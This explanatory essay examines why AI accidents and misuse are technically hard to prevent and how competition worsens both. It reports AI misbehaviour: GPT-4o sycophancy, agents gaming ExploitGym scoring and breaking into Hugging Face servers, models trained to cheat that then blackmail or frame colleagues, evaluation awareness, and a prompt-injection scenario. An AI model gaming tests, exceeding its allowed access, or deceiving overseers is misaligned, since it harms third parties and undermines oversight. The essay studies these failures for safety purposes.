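# Why AI accidents and misuse are technically hard to prevent, and how competition makes both more likely

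## What counts as an accident, a misuse and a safety margin

An accident happens when an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm that nobody wanted, and a misuse happens when someone uses the system to do harm on purpose. Companies that build AI systems try to prevent both, with partial success. One explanation for why they fall short is partly technical: the way developers make and deploy today's systems leaves even a careful company unable to show that its product is safe. The other part of the explanation is that companies race for customers and states race for military advantage, so they benefit from moving fast and take less care than the technical difficulty calls for.

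### How developers make and release a model

The systems at issue are general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which learn from broad data and can serve for many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. They first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet, then begin pre-training, the first large training run. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A large model has billions or trillions of weights. During pre-training, a language model guesses the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little when the guess is wrong. After weeks or months of this on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model can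 produce grammatical text, facts and working computer code. Programmers did not write these abilities in and cannot simply read them off the weights.

A model that has only been pre-trained will continue a recipe for poison as readily as a sonnet. Post-training, a second and smaller round of training, shapes how the model behaves and what it refuses. Developers train the model on chosen examples, then let it produce answers and reward the good ones. Human raters score the answers for some tasks, while automatic checks can score mathematics and code.

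The company then builds a product around the model and adds safeguards, which are measures that block or limit harmful behaviour or use. These include the refusals from post-training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. The company may keep the weights on its own servers and let customers reach the model through a website or programming interface, or it may publish them as open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. A chatbot answers a person who can read each reply before acting on it. An agent uses tools such as a web browser, code editor or email account to take a series of actions toward a goal with little human input between steps, so people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

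### Accident, misuse and structural risk

An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user of an AI system intended, while a misuse is harm that someone intentionally uses the system to cause. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noted that talk of misuse directs attention to the motives and access of a malicious individual, and talk of accidents to the competence or caution of an engineer. Usage varies, though, and *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) follows a practice from software security by counting accidental wrong use as "misuse" too.

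Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the terms "accident" and "misuse" left out a great deal, because both describe only the last step in a chain of causes. They gave the example of the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one reading (historians still argue over it) this helped to turn defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. This is structural risk, in which incentives and circumstances make harm likely even though nobody errs or intends it. The test is whether changing any single actor's behaviour would leave the level of risk roughly the same. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and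 colleagues use nearly the same test, and add that fixing one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm either.

A harm can be an ordinary accident or misuse and also have a structural cause, which is the more important point for the argument about competition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists competitive pressure as a "risk amplifier" that makes harms of every class more likely, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats races the same way.

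### Three hard cases

Intent is harder to determine from an event than the definitions suggest. In *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from published documents, intent is often ambiguous or missing. Of its entries on the concentration of power, for instance, 35% presented the risk as intentional, 33% as unintentional and 31% as something else.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), nobody had ordered the intrusion and the usual protections were off. This was an accident because no person meant to harm the company, though to the victim it looks like a burglary. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, which covers a similar intrusion into an Australian government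 agency, refers to a "rogue" agent. Shah and colleagues would classify such a case as misalignment if the system knew, in their very broad sense of knowing, that it was acting against its developer's intent. They would reserve "mistakes" for harm that a system causes unknowingly. Both are accidents if the definition depends only on what people intended.

The other dispute over this case is about blame, because "accident" can sound like an excuse for a company that took a foreseeable risk by testing hacking skill with protections off. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, placed negligent harm between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. That seems right, at least for products, since calling a harm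 an accident means only that nobody intended it, and someone may still have been careless.

Suppose an agent reads a web page for its user, finds a line that a stranger planted there telling it to forward the user's email to an unknown address, and obeys. This is a misuse, because a person intended the harm and used an AI system to do it, but that person was not the user. Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse does not fit this case, because it refers to what "the user" instructs. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) says that misuse presupposes a kind of alignment between the system and its user's bad aims, which does not fit either, since the user here is the victim. Grey and Segerie do classify attacks on AI systems as misuse, and in *The AI risk repository* 75% of the entries on such attacks and the weaknesses behind them trace the risk to an intentional act. An engineer could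 still object that the agent malfunctioned by mistaking a piece of text for a command, and that fixing this would stop the attack whatever the stranger wanted.

The last case is an officer who approves a strike because a program has mistaken a farm lorry for a missile launcher. The officer intended to harm a launcher's crew, but neither the officer nor the developer intended to harm the farmer, so this is an accident. It is more than plain human error, even though the program only advised, because people are known to trust the output of AI systems without enough scrutiny, and a developer can foresee this tendency, called automation bias. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* describes a study in which people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when correction took effort or when they already trusted AI. If officers resemble the people in that study,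 requiring human approval for each decision is a weaker check than it looks. And if the officer has only seconds to decide because the enemy's officers take only seconds, the accident has a structural cause, since a more careful replacement would have just as little time.

### What a safety margin is

If engineers expect a bridge to carry at most 100 tonnes, they may build it to bear 200, because the steel may have hidden flaws and traffic forecasts can be wrong. The extra 100 tonnes is a safety margin, the difference between what tests and calculations have shown a structure can safely handle and the demands placed on it in use.

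For a general-purpose model, nobody can write down either number. Bengio and colleagues note that systems in mature safety-critical industries must often meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. The margin therefore consists of the time a developer spends on testing, the evidence it demands before release, and the restrictions it keeps while the evidence is thin. In 2025, for example, several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards.

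Developers can test safeguards with red teams, testers who play the part of attackers, but real attackers may put in far more effort than any test allows. Shah and colleagues describe a way to compensate, which is the nearest equivalent to overloading a bridge on purpose. The developer can give the red team full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosen the safeguards, and see whether they still hold.

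How wide the margin should be depends on how much the next model may surprise its developers. Shah and colleagues argue that less predictable progress calls for wider margins, until at some point adequate protection becomes too expensive for anyone. They think developers can cope as long as jumps in ability are not too large, too frequent or too general, and they expect jumps to stay within those limits. That forecast has some historical support, and much of the cost of caution depends on whether it is right.

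Developers also reduce safety margins deliberately. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit, so market rivalry was only part of the cause.

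### The argument in eight premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers cannot fully specify what they intend. Training increases a measurable quantity that captures only part of it.
2. Neither inspection nor testing can yet show that a model is safe. Researchers often cannot trace why a model gave an output, and its behaviour in tests is an unreliable guide to its behaviour in the world (the evaluation gap).
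3. No screen cleanly separates harmful use from legitimate use, because the same knowledge serves both. A system that writes useful code can also help to write malware.
4. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.
5. Wide deployment spreads faults. A few models underlie products in health care, finance and education, and a flaw in one of them can reach every product built on it.
6. Commercial and military competition rewards speed.
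7. Part of the harm falls on people outside the transaction, so it does not enter the developer's calculation. Economists call such a cost an externality.
8. No competitor gains by slowing down alone, since the others carry on.

The first five imply that a careful developer needs a wide margin. The last three imply that competitors will keep a narrower one than they would choose under a common rule, meaning a limit or safety requirement that binds all of them. Together, they imply that competition makes accidents and misuse more likely, but they don't establish how likely either is.

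Either group of premises could be false while the other holds. If safety were easy to demonstrate, the main effect of a race might be to bring good products to market early. The technical problems would remain if speed brought no commercial advantage, but developers could take their time over them. Premises 7 and 8 are also distinct. Externalities would tempt even a monopolist to spend too little on safety. Premise 8 applies even to a company that cares about strangers, because its restraint may only give the market to a rival that does not. Premise 6 is the most open to challenge as stated, because customers pay for reliability as well as novelty, and a company can lose them if its product fails in public. Competition widens the safety margin where that effect is strong.

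The main official statement of similar claims is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to produce under a mandate from the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Bengio and colleagues sort ten challenges for managing AI risk into four categories:

- **Gaps in scientific understanding** cover premises 1 and 2.
- **Information asymmetries** have no premise of their own. Developers know what data they used and what safety problems came up along the way, and much of this they do not disclose, so regulators and customers have even less to go on than premise 2 implies.
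- **Market failures** take in premises 6 and 7 and much of premise 8: a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. It is also unclear whether existing liability law can make developers pay for the harm they cause.
- **Institutional design and coordination challenges** include premise 5, along with the mismatch between models that improve from month to month and laws that take years to pass.

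Premises 3 and 4 draw on other parts of the same work, which cover malicious use and open weights. The work is worded more cautiously than the premises. Bengio and colleagues write that companies "may" face a trade-off between speed and safety, and they find little evidence so far on the long-term effectiveness of the common safety measures that leading developers have voluntarily adopted. Premise 8 is stated without qualification, so it is stronger than the work supports.

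## Training rewards only part of what developers want

A trained model can behave badly even when the training code has no bugs. The problem then comes from the quantity that the developers told the program to increase.

### From an intention to a score

Developers want things like honest answers and working software, but no formula captures either, so they choose a proxy objective, a quantity that a computer can calculate and that usually goes up when the model does what they want. For software, this may be the share of automated tests that the model's code passes. For conversation, it is often the output of a reward model, a second model trained on human ratings so that it can grade far more answers than people could. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, point out that a learned reward always contains some error, because data are limited and raters are biased.

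In reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model's own answers, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjustment depends only on the score. Training therefore makes correct answers more common when raters prefer them for being correct, but if raters prefer answers that sound confident, it makes the model sound more confident whether or not it becomes more accurate.

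The gap between score and intent tends to widen as training continues. Early on, a model rarely finds an answer that exploits a flaw in the scoring, so a better score mostly means better work. A model that is more capable or trained for longer tries more kinds of answers, and some of them exploit such flaws. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Kwa and colleagues describe an early case from 2016, in which an agent trained on a racing video game got a high score without completing the course.

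### How much quality a high score buys

Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. About one answer in 430 scores 4 or more. An answer that scores exactly 4 has an expected quality of 2, because quality and error have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average. An answer that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. The gap between score and expected quality grows from 2 to 3, but expected quality also rises, so a proxy with this kind of error is still worth pursuing. In general, expected quality is the score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. If the error had a variance of 3, that share would be a quarter, and an answer scoring 4 would have an expected quality of only 1.

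The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Wealth is distributed this way, unlike height. If ten people own a billion dollars between them, most likely one is very rich and the other nine have ordinary wealth. Similarly, if errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, an enormous score most likely comes from an answer of ordinary quality with an enormous error.

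The table compares normally distributed errors with errors that follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. Quality is normally distributed in both columns.

| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

When a score has heavy-tailed errors, picking the answer with the highest score eventually works no better than picking at random. Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected quality of answers that reach a required score falls back to the average as that requirement rises without limit. Their proof covers any quality with a finite mean and any independent error whose tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people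 make it a target. They also prove that if the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit as the required score does.

Developers commonly restrain the search by penalising a model for straying from its starting point. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × divergence,

where the divergence measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. With heavy-tailed errors this brake can fail, because a model can answer as before almost every time and very occasionally produce an answer with a gigantic error. If one answer in a thousand scores a million, the average score rises by a thousand while the model's behaviour has hardly changed, and neither has its usefulness.

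*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives mildly reassuring evidence on whether real scoring errors look like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, the larger with about 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts and by searching for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. However, these models were small even in 2024, and the hopeful theorem also requires error and quality to be independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. Flattery, for example, can raise a rater's opinion of an answer while making the answer less accurate, so the error grows as quality falls. They also cite earlier experiments in which true performance began to fall once training had moved a model too far from its starting point.

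A score with a maximum, such as a pass or a fail, rules out gigantic errors but not cheating. If a task can't be done honestly, every passing answer is a cheat, so a system that rewards passing rewards only cheating, which turned out to matter in 2026.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a slight tendency to encourage bad decisions could affect many people.

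According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's training combines several reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

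The company's tests then missed the problem. Its standard evaluations of behaviour looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The group seemed to like the update, but this was weak evidence because the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons used to collect training data, and people who reward flattery there will reward it again in a test. The only useful warning came from expert testers who said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

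OpenAI had already stated in writing what it wanted, yet the combined reward favoured different behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a whole section against sycophancy.

How much the thumbs signal contributed is less certain. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without that signal. The model's standing instructions may also have contributed. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted those instructions before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could explain some of the flattery. OpenAI also changed the instructions to reduce the problem before it had restored the old model. By OpenAI's account, however, the instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because it resulted from a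 combination of several changes in training.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. To pass a task, an agent has to retrieve a piece of data called a flag from the target program. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill and used flag retrieval as a proxy.

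According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Some are probably unintentionally impossible, because the vulnerability does not allow an attack. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they exchanged ways to cheat.

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' messages and written reasoning, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did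 not plan to release. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI had not actually switched that check on. Some agents thought Hugging Face's servers might hold clues about the scorer. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, but did not have time to check the classifications carefully. Of the 100 agents, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60% were mainly trying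 to understand or obtain the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or earlier attempts.

OpenAI's report puts more weight on agents searching for solutions. Both accounts describe reward hacking, but they suggest different precautions. Keeping answers off the internet would deal with agents that copy them, but would do little about agents that study the scoring system, which every automatic test must have.

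METR did not investigate how the agents came to behave this way, so the evidence on training comes from OpenAI itself. The company reviewed its records and found that cheating had increased during the training runs that led to the main model. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a full reward, and training reinforced what it had done. OpenAI also found that models had learned to probe the computers they were running on, particularly when a tool they expected to use was missing or broken. The company says its training runs are so large that it struggles to make sure every task can be done in the intended way. When a model is rewarded for completing a broken task by going out of bounds, training reinforces that behavior too.

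This makes the break-in look more like the product of many rewards that OpenAI had given by mistake than a sudden malfunction. Clearer instructions might not have helped much, because agents often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and METR found that such doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent set its doubts aside, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

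OpenAI describes the circumstances as a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. That is partly fair, since most products do not set an agent an impossible hacking task and let it work for days. But models from other companies cheat on tests too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar escapes and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

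### Does learned cheating spread?

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tests also misbehaves in other ways. If it does not, developers could treat reward hacking as a quality control problem. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. A correct program would fail, so the model could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing the expected outputs straight into its code. The instructions hinted at how to do this. They ran the training five times, and by the end the models that had learned to cheat did so almost 100% of the time.

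Jose and Stastny then put the models in situations that had nothing to do with programming tests. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. In a third evaluation, an AI auditor invented conversations that probed for eight kinds of misconduct. The combined score for misbehaviour rose as cheating became more common, and ended between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the run. The score did not rise in this way for models that never learned to cheat.

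They also tried two ways of preventing the spread while letting the model cheat. The first was to tell it during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. Models trained this way still cheated, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Plausibly, a model trained on shortcuts also learns to ignore what its developers want, but only if the shortcuts are forbidden.

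The second method was to give the model the same idea beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then spoke well of reward hacking in answer to a wide range of questions and kept to that view when challenged, but the training did not prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. After the model learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any of the runs without the documents.

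These results come from one moderately sized model in contrived scenarios graded by another AI system, and the hints made cheating easier to learn than usual. They don't show that ordinary training produces models that blackmail. Jose and Stastny also mention a separate study that found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable, so the remedy that worked here may not work everywhere. The experiment still gives developers a reason to worry about broken tasks, even when the cheating itself does no damage.

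### Can better feedback close the gap?

An optimist can reply that these problems are engineering mistakes, and that companies can fix their tasks, gather better ratings and train their models not to cheat. The success of today's chatbots suggests that a proxy can be useful without being perfect. The calculation for light-tailed errors supports this, because in that case quality keeps rising with the score.

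Optimists can point to a good deal of evidence. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, its models' tendency to attack computers outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes that allowed cheating, training no longer taught their model to cheat, and the wider misbehaviour did not appear. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

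But better feedback is still a proxy for what developers want. OpenAI added the thumbs signal to improve its feedback, and says this probably made the model worse by changing the balance among signals that had been working tolerably well. More tests of behaviour won't necessarily reveal such a mistake, as the artificial documents showed. And some of the hundredfold improvement comes from instructions that restrain a model in use. These are valuable, but they don't change what the model learned in training, and OpenAI's researchers were running the models without them in July.

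Deciding what counts as cheating is also difficult. OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want an agent to find hidden shortcuts. A programmer who uses an existing library saves time, but a scoring program may not distinguish this from copying the answer key, since both can produce the same correct output. Punishing every unexpected solution would make the model less useful, so developers have to decide which shortcuts to allow for each task.

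That work gets harder as models become more capable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the research, argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of local bugs, partly because models can now reason about how they are being evaluated. The agents in July did this, and put great effort into defeating a check that did not exist. OpenAI also expects some hacks to slip through as its tasks become more complex and its models more capable.

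The gap can therefore shrink for failures that developers know about while new gaps open elsewhere. Nobody knows how fast each happens, and a figure such as "the vast majority of observed hacks" can't settle the question because it excludes hacks that nobody has observed. OpenAI didn't discover some of the cheating its training had rewarded until it reviewed the records after the break-in.

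## Why inspection and testing cannot show that a system is safe

Engineers can show that a machine is safe by proving that its design meets a specification, inspecting how it works inside, or testing it and counting the failures. Developers can learn something about an AI model from all three methods, and inspection and testing have both improved since 2025. But none of the methods can yet support a claim such as "this model will give dangerous instructions less than once in a billion conversations", and a product with hundreds of millions of users needs a claim roughly that strong.

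### Proof against a specification

A proof covers every case at once. For example, a mathematician can define what it means for a program to sort a list of numbers (each number is at least as large as the one before it, and none is missing) and then prove from the code that the output always meets this definition. Testing cannot show this, because there are infinitely many lists.

Proving a chatbot harmless in the same way would require a mathematical definition of harmless text. Whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. For example, knowing that a certain dose of a painkiller is dangerous may protect one reader and harm another. Nobody has a complete specification of harmless behaviour, and any formula a developer wrote would be another proxy.

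Mathematicians can prove narrower claims, such as that a small program for classifying film reviews gives the same verdict when someone swaps words for synonyms from a fixed list. A common method is to calculate, layer by layer, bounds on how far a change in the input could move the numbers inside the network. These bounds loosen at each layer, so for a large model they often become too wide to rule anything out. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation*, which concerns aircraft computers, that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it. A language model gets its internal structure from training, which favours high scores over ease of proof. Some researchers therefore try to bound the probability of harm instead of proving that harm is impossible, as in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026).

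Developers can also prove things about the ordinary software around a model. They might prove that an agent's payment program never sends more than $100 at a time, and that limit would hold whatever the model did. But the proof would not rule out fraudulent payments within the limit.

### What inspection can read

A developer can look at every weight in its model, but working out what the numbers mean is difficult. When a model processes a text, each unit in the network produces a number, called its activation. A concept such as poison or Paris usually corresponds to a pattern across many units rather than to a single unit, and each unit takes part in many patterns. This distributed representation lets a network store more concepts than it has units, but it also causes some confusion between them.

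Suppose a tiny network has two units and three concepts, A, B and C. When A is present, it adds 1 to the left unit's activation and nothing to the right's. B adds −0.5 on the left and 0.87 on the right, and C adds −0.5 and −0.87, so the three patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart. To detect A, a researcher measures how far the activations point in A's direction, which here is the left unit's activation. The reading is 1 if only A is present and 0.5 if A and B are. If all three are present, the patterns cancel and the reading is 0, the same as if none were. A network can tolerate this because few concepts matter for any one text, but the researcher would fail to detect A even though it was present.

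Researchers can nevertheless read some concepts in large models. They collect activations from texts with and without the concept and use a linear probe to find the direction that best separates the two groups. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites work that used probes on Llama-3.3-70B, the open-weight model that Jose and Stastny taught to cheat, to detect whether it was treating a text as a test. Researchers can also add a concept's direction to the activations or remove it, which gives stronger evidence than a probe reading because it shows whether the direction affects what the model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real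 users.

Anthropic now uses interpretability tools when it audits new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator uses the tools to examine the model's internal states in each conversation of the audit. An AI judge then scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the readings connect a given state, such as treating the situation as a test, to one of the model's choices.

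This evidence is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. A probe for deception detects only the forms its designers anticipated, so a model may still be deceptive when the probe finds nothing. Activations also exist only while the model is processing a particular text, so inspecting them reveals little about how it would process texts the inspector didn't run. The weights are the same for every text, but nobody can yet work out from them how a large model will respond to everything that people might write.

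Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is much easier to read than activations. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied on this reasoning to find out what the agents were trying to do. But models can leave things out, so Li and colleagues treat what a model writes about being tested as a lower bound on what it recognises. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent.

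### The rule of three

A developer can test a model without a theory of how it works, by giving it many tasks and counting the failures. If there are none, the developer still has to decide how much that proves.

Let p be the chance that the system fails in any one use, and suppose that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of tasks as real use. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n tests in a row is

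(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If p is large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which the luck required has a probability below 5%. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05, which is very nearly 3, so the largest p that survives is

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, then its failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. The 95% means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than one time in 20.

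A million tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 per million. If people use the product 100 million times a day, it could fail 300 times a day. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, a developer needs 3 billion tests without a failure. Even at that rate, the product would fail about once every ten days.

These figures assume that the model passes every test. A single failure in n tests raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer then retrains the model to remove the failure, the result is a different model, so strictly speaking the developer has to start the count of tests again.

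Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of reasoning to programs that fly aircraft. They considered a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If a program just met this target, engineers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure, and engineers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the wait enough. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input was 98% after programmers had removed one bug and less than 0.1% after they had removed six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because each repair leaves rarer bugs behind. Littlewood, in *The Problems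 of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that people can scientifically justify claiming only relatively modest levels of reliability.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars had fatal crashes at the same rate as American drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

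AI developers have an advantage because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. At one test per second, 3 billion tests would take one copy 95 years but 1,000 copies only five weeks. A person who spent a minute judging each answer would need 5,700 years of nonstop work, so developers use another model as a grader, which also makes mistakes. If the grader catches only half of the harmful answers, a million tests with no answers flagged support an upper bound of 6 harmful answers per million instead of 3.

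Engineers often back up unreliable parts. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 uses, and a separate filter misses one harmful answer in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer gets through once in 100 million uses. But the same odd phrasing may make both fail. If the filter misses one in ten of the harmful answers the model actually gives, the rate is one in 100,000, a thousand times worse. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to backup programs in aircraft. Experiments can't show that the programs fail independently at such low rates, because that would again take more testing than anyone can do.

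### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Researchers can get around part of this problem by recording more than a pass or a fail. Language models answer the same question differently on different tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of tries on which a query produces a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability. A query that got a harmless answer in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. These small probabilities can help researchers predict what will happen when more people ask more questions.

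The forecast depends on how the elicitation probability of the worst query in a batch rises as the batch grows. Suppose this probability is 10⁻⁶ for the worst of 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 1,000. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that the exponent tends to keep shrinking by the same fraction with each tenfold increase. At 10,000 queries, it should then be about 2.7, so the worst query should work about once in 460 tries. At 100,000 queries, the worst should work about once in 60. More formally, if p is the elicitation probability of the worst query, then −log(−log p) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

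They tried this on models from 2024, using automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is an achievement, because the method is predicting failures nobody has yet observed, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin for a release decision. In broader trials, the method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time.

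*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate, with fewer samples, how likely a model is to give a rare harmful answer to a given query. The method alters the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the change. If a certain harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. Testers still have to think of the query before they can estimate its risk.

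OpenAI has tried testing models on real conversations instead of invented queries. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those seen after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. Among the kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. A set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly predicted it correctly in 7 of 13, which is about what chance would produce.

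The simulation was less good at forecasting exact rates. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2, about 21 times as many, mainly because the simulated software did not match the real software. Overall, their forecasts were no better than guessing that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. This is somewhat reassuring, because it means a developer can learn a good deal about a new model from the record of the old one. But the guess fails when the new model does something new, and developers most need to know about those cases.

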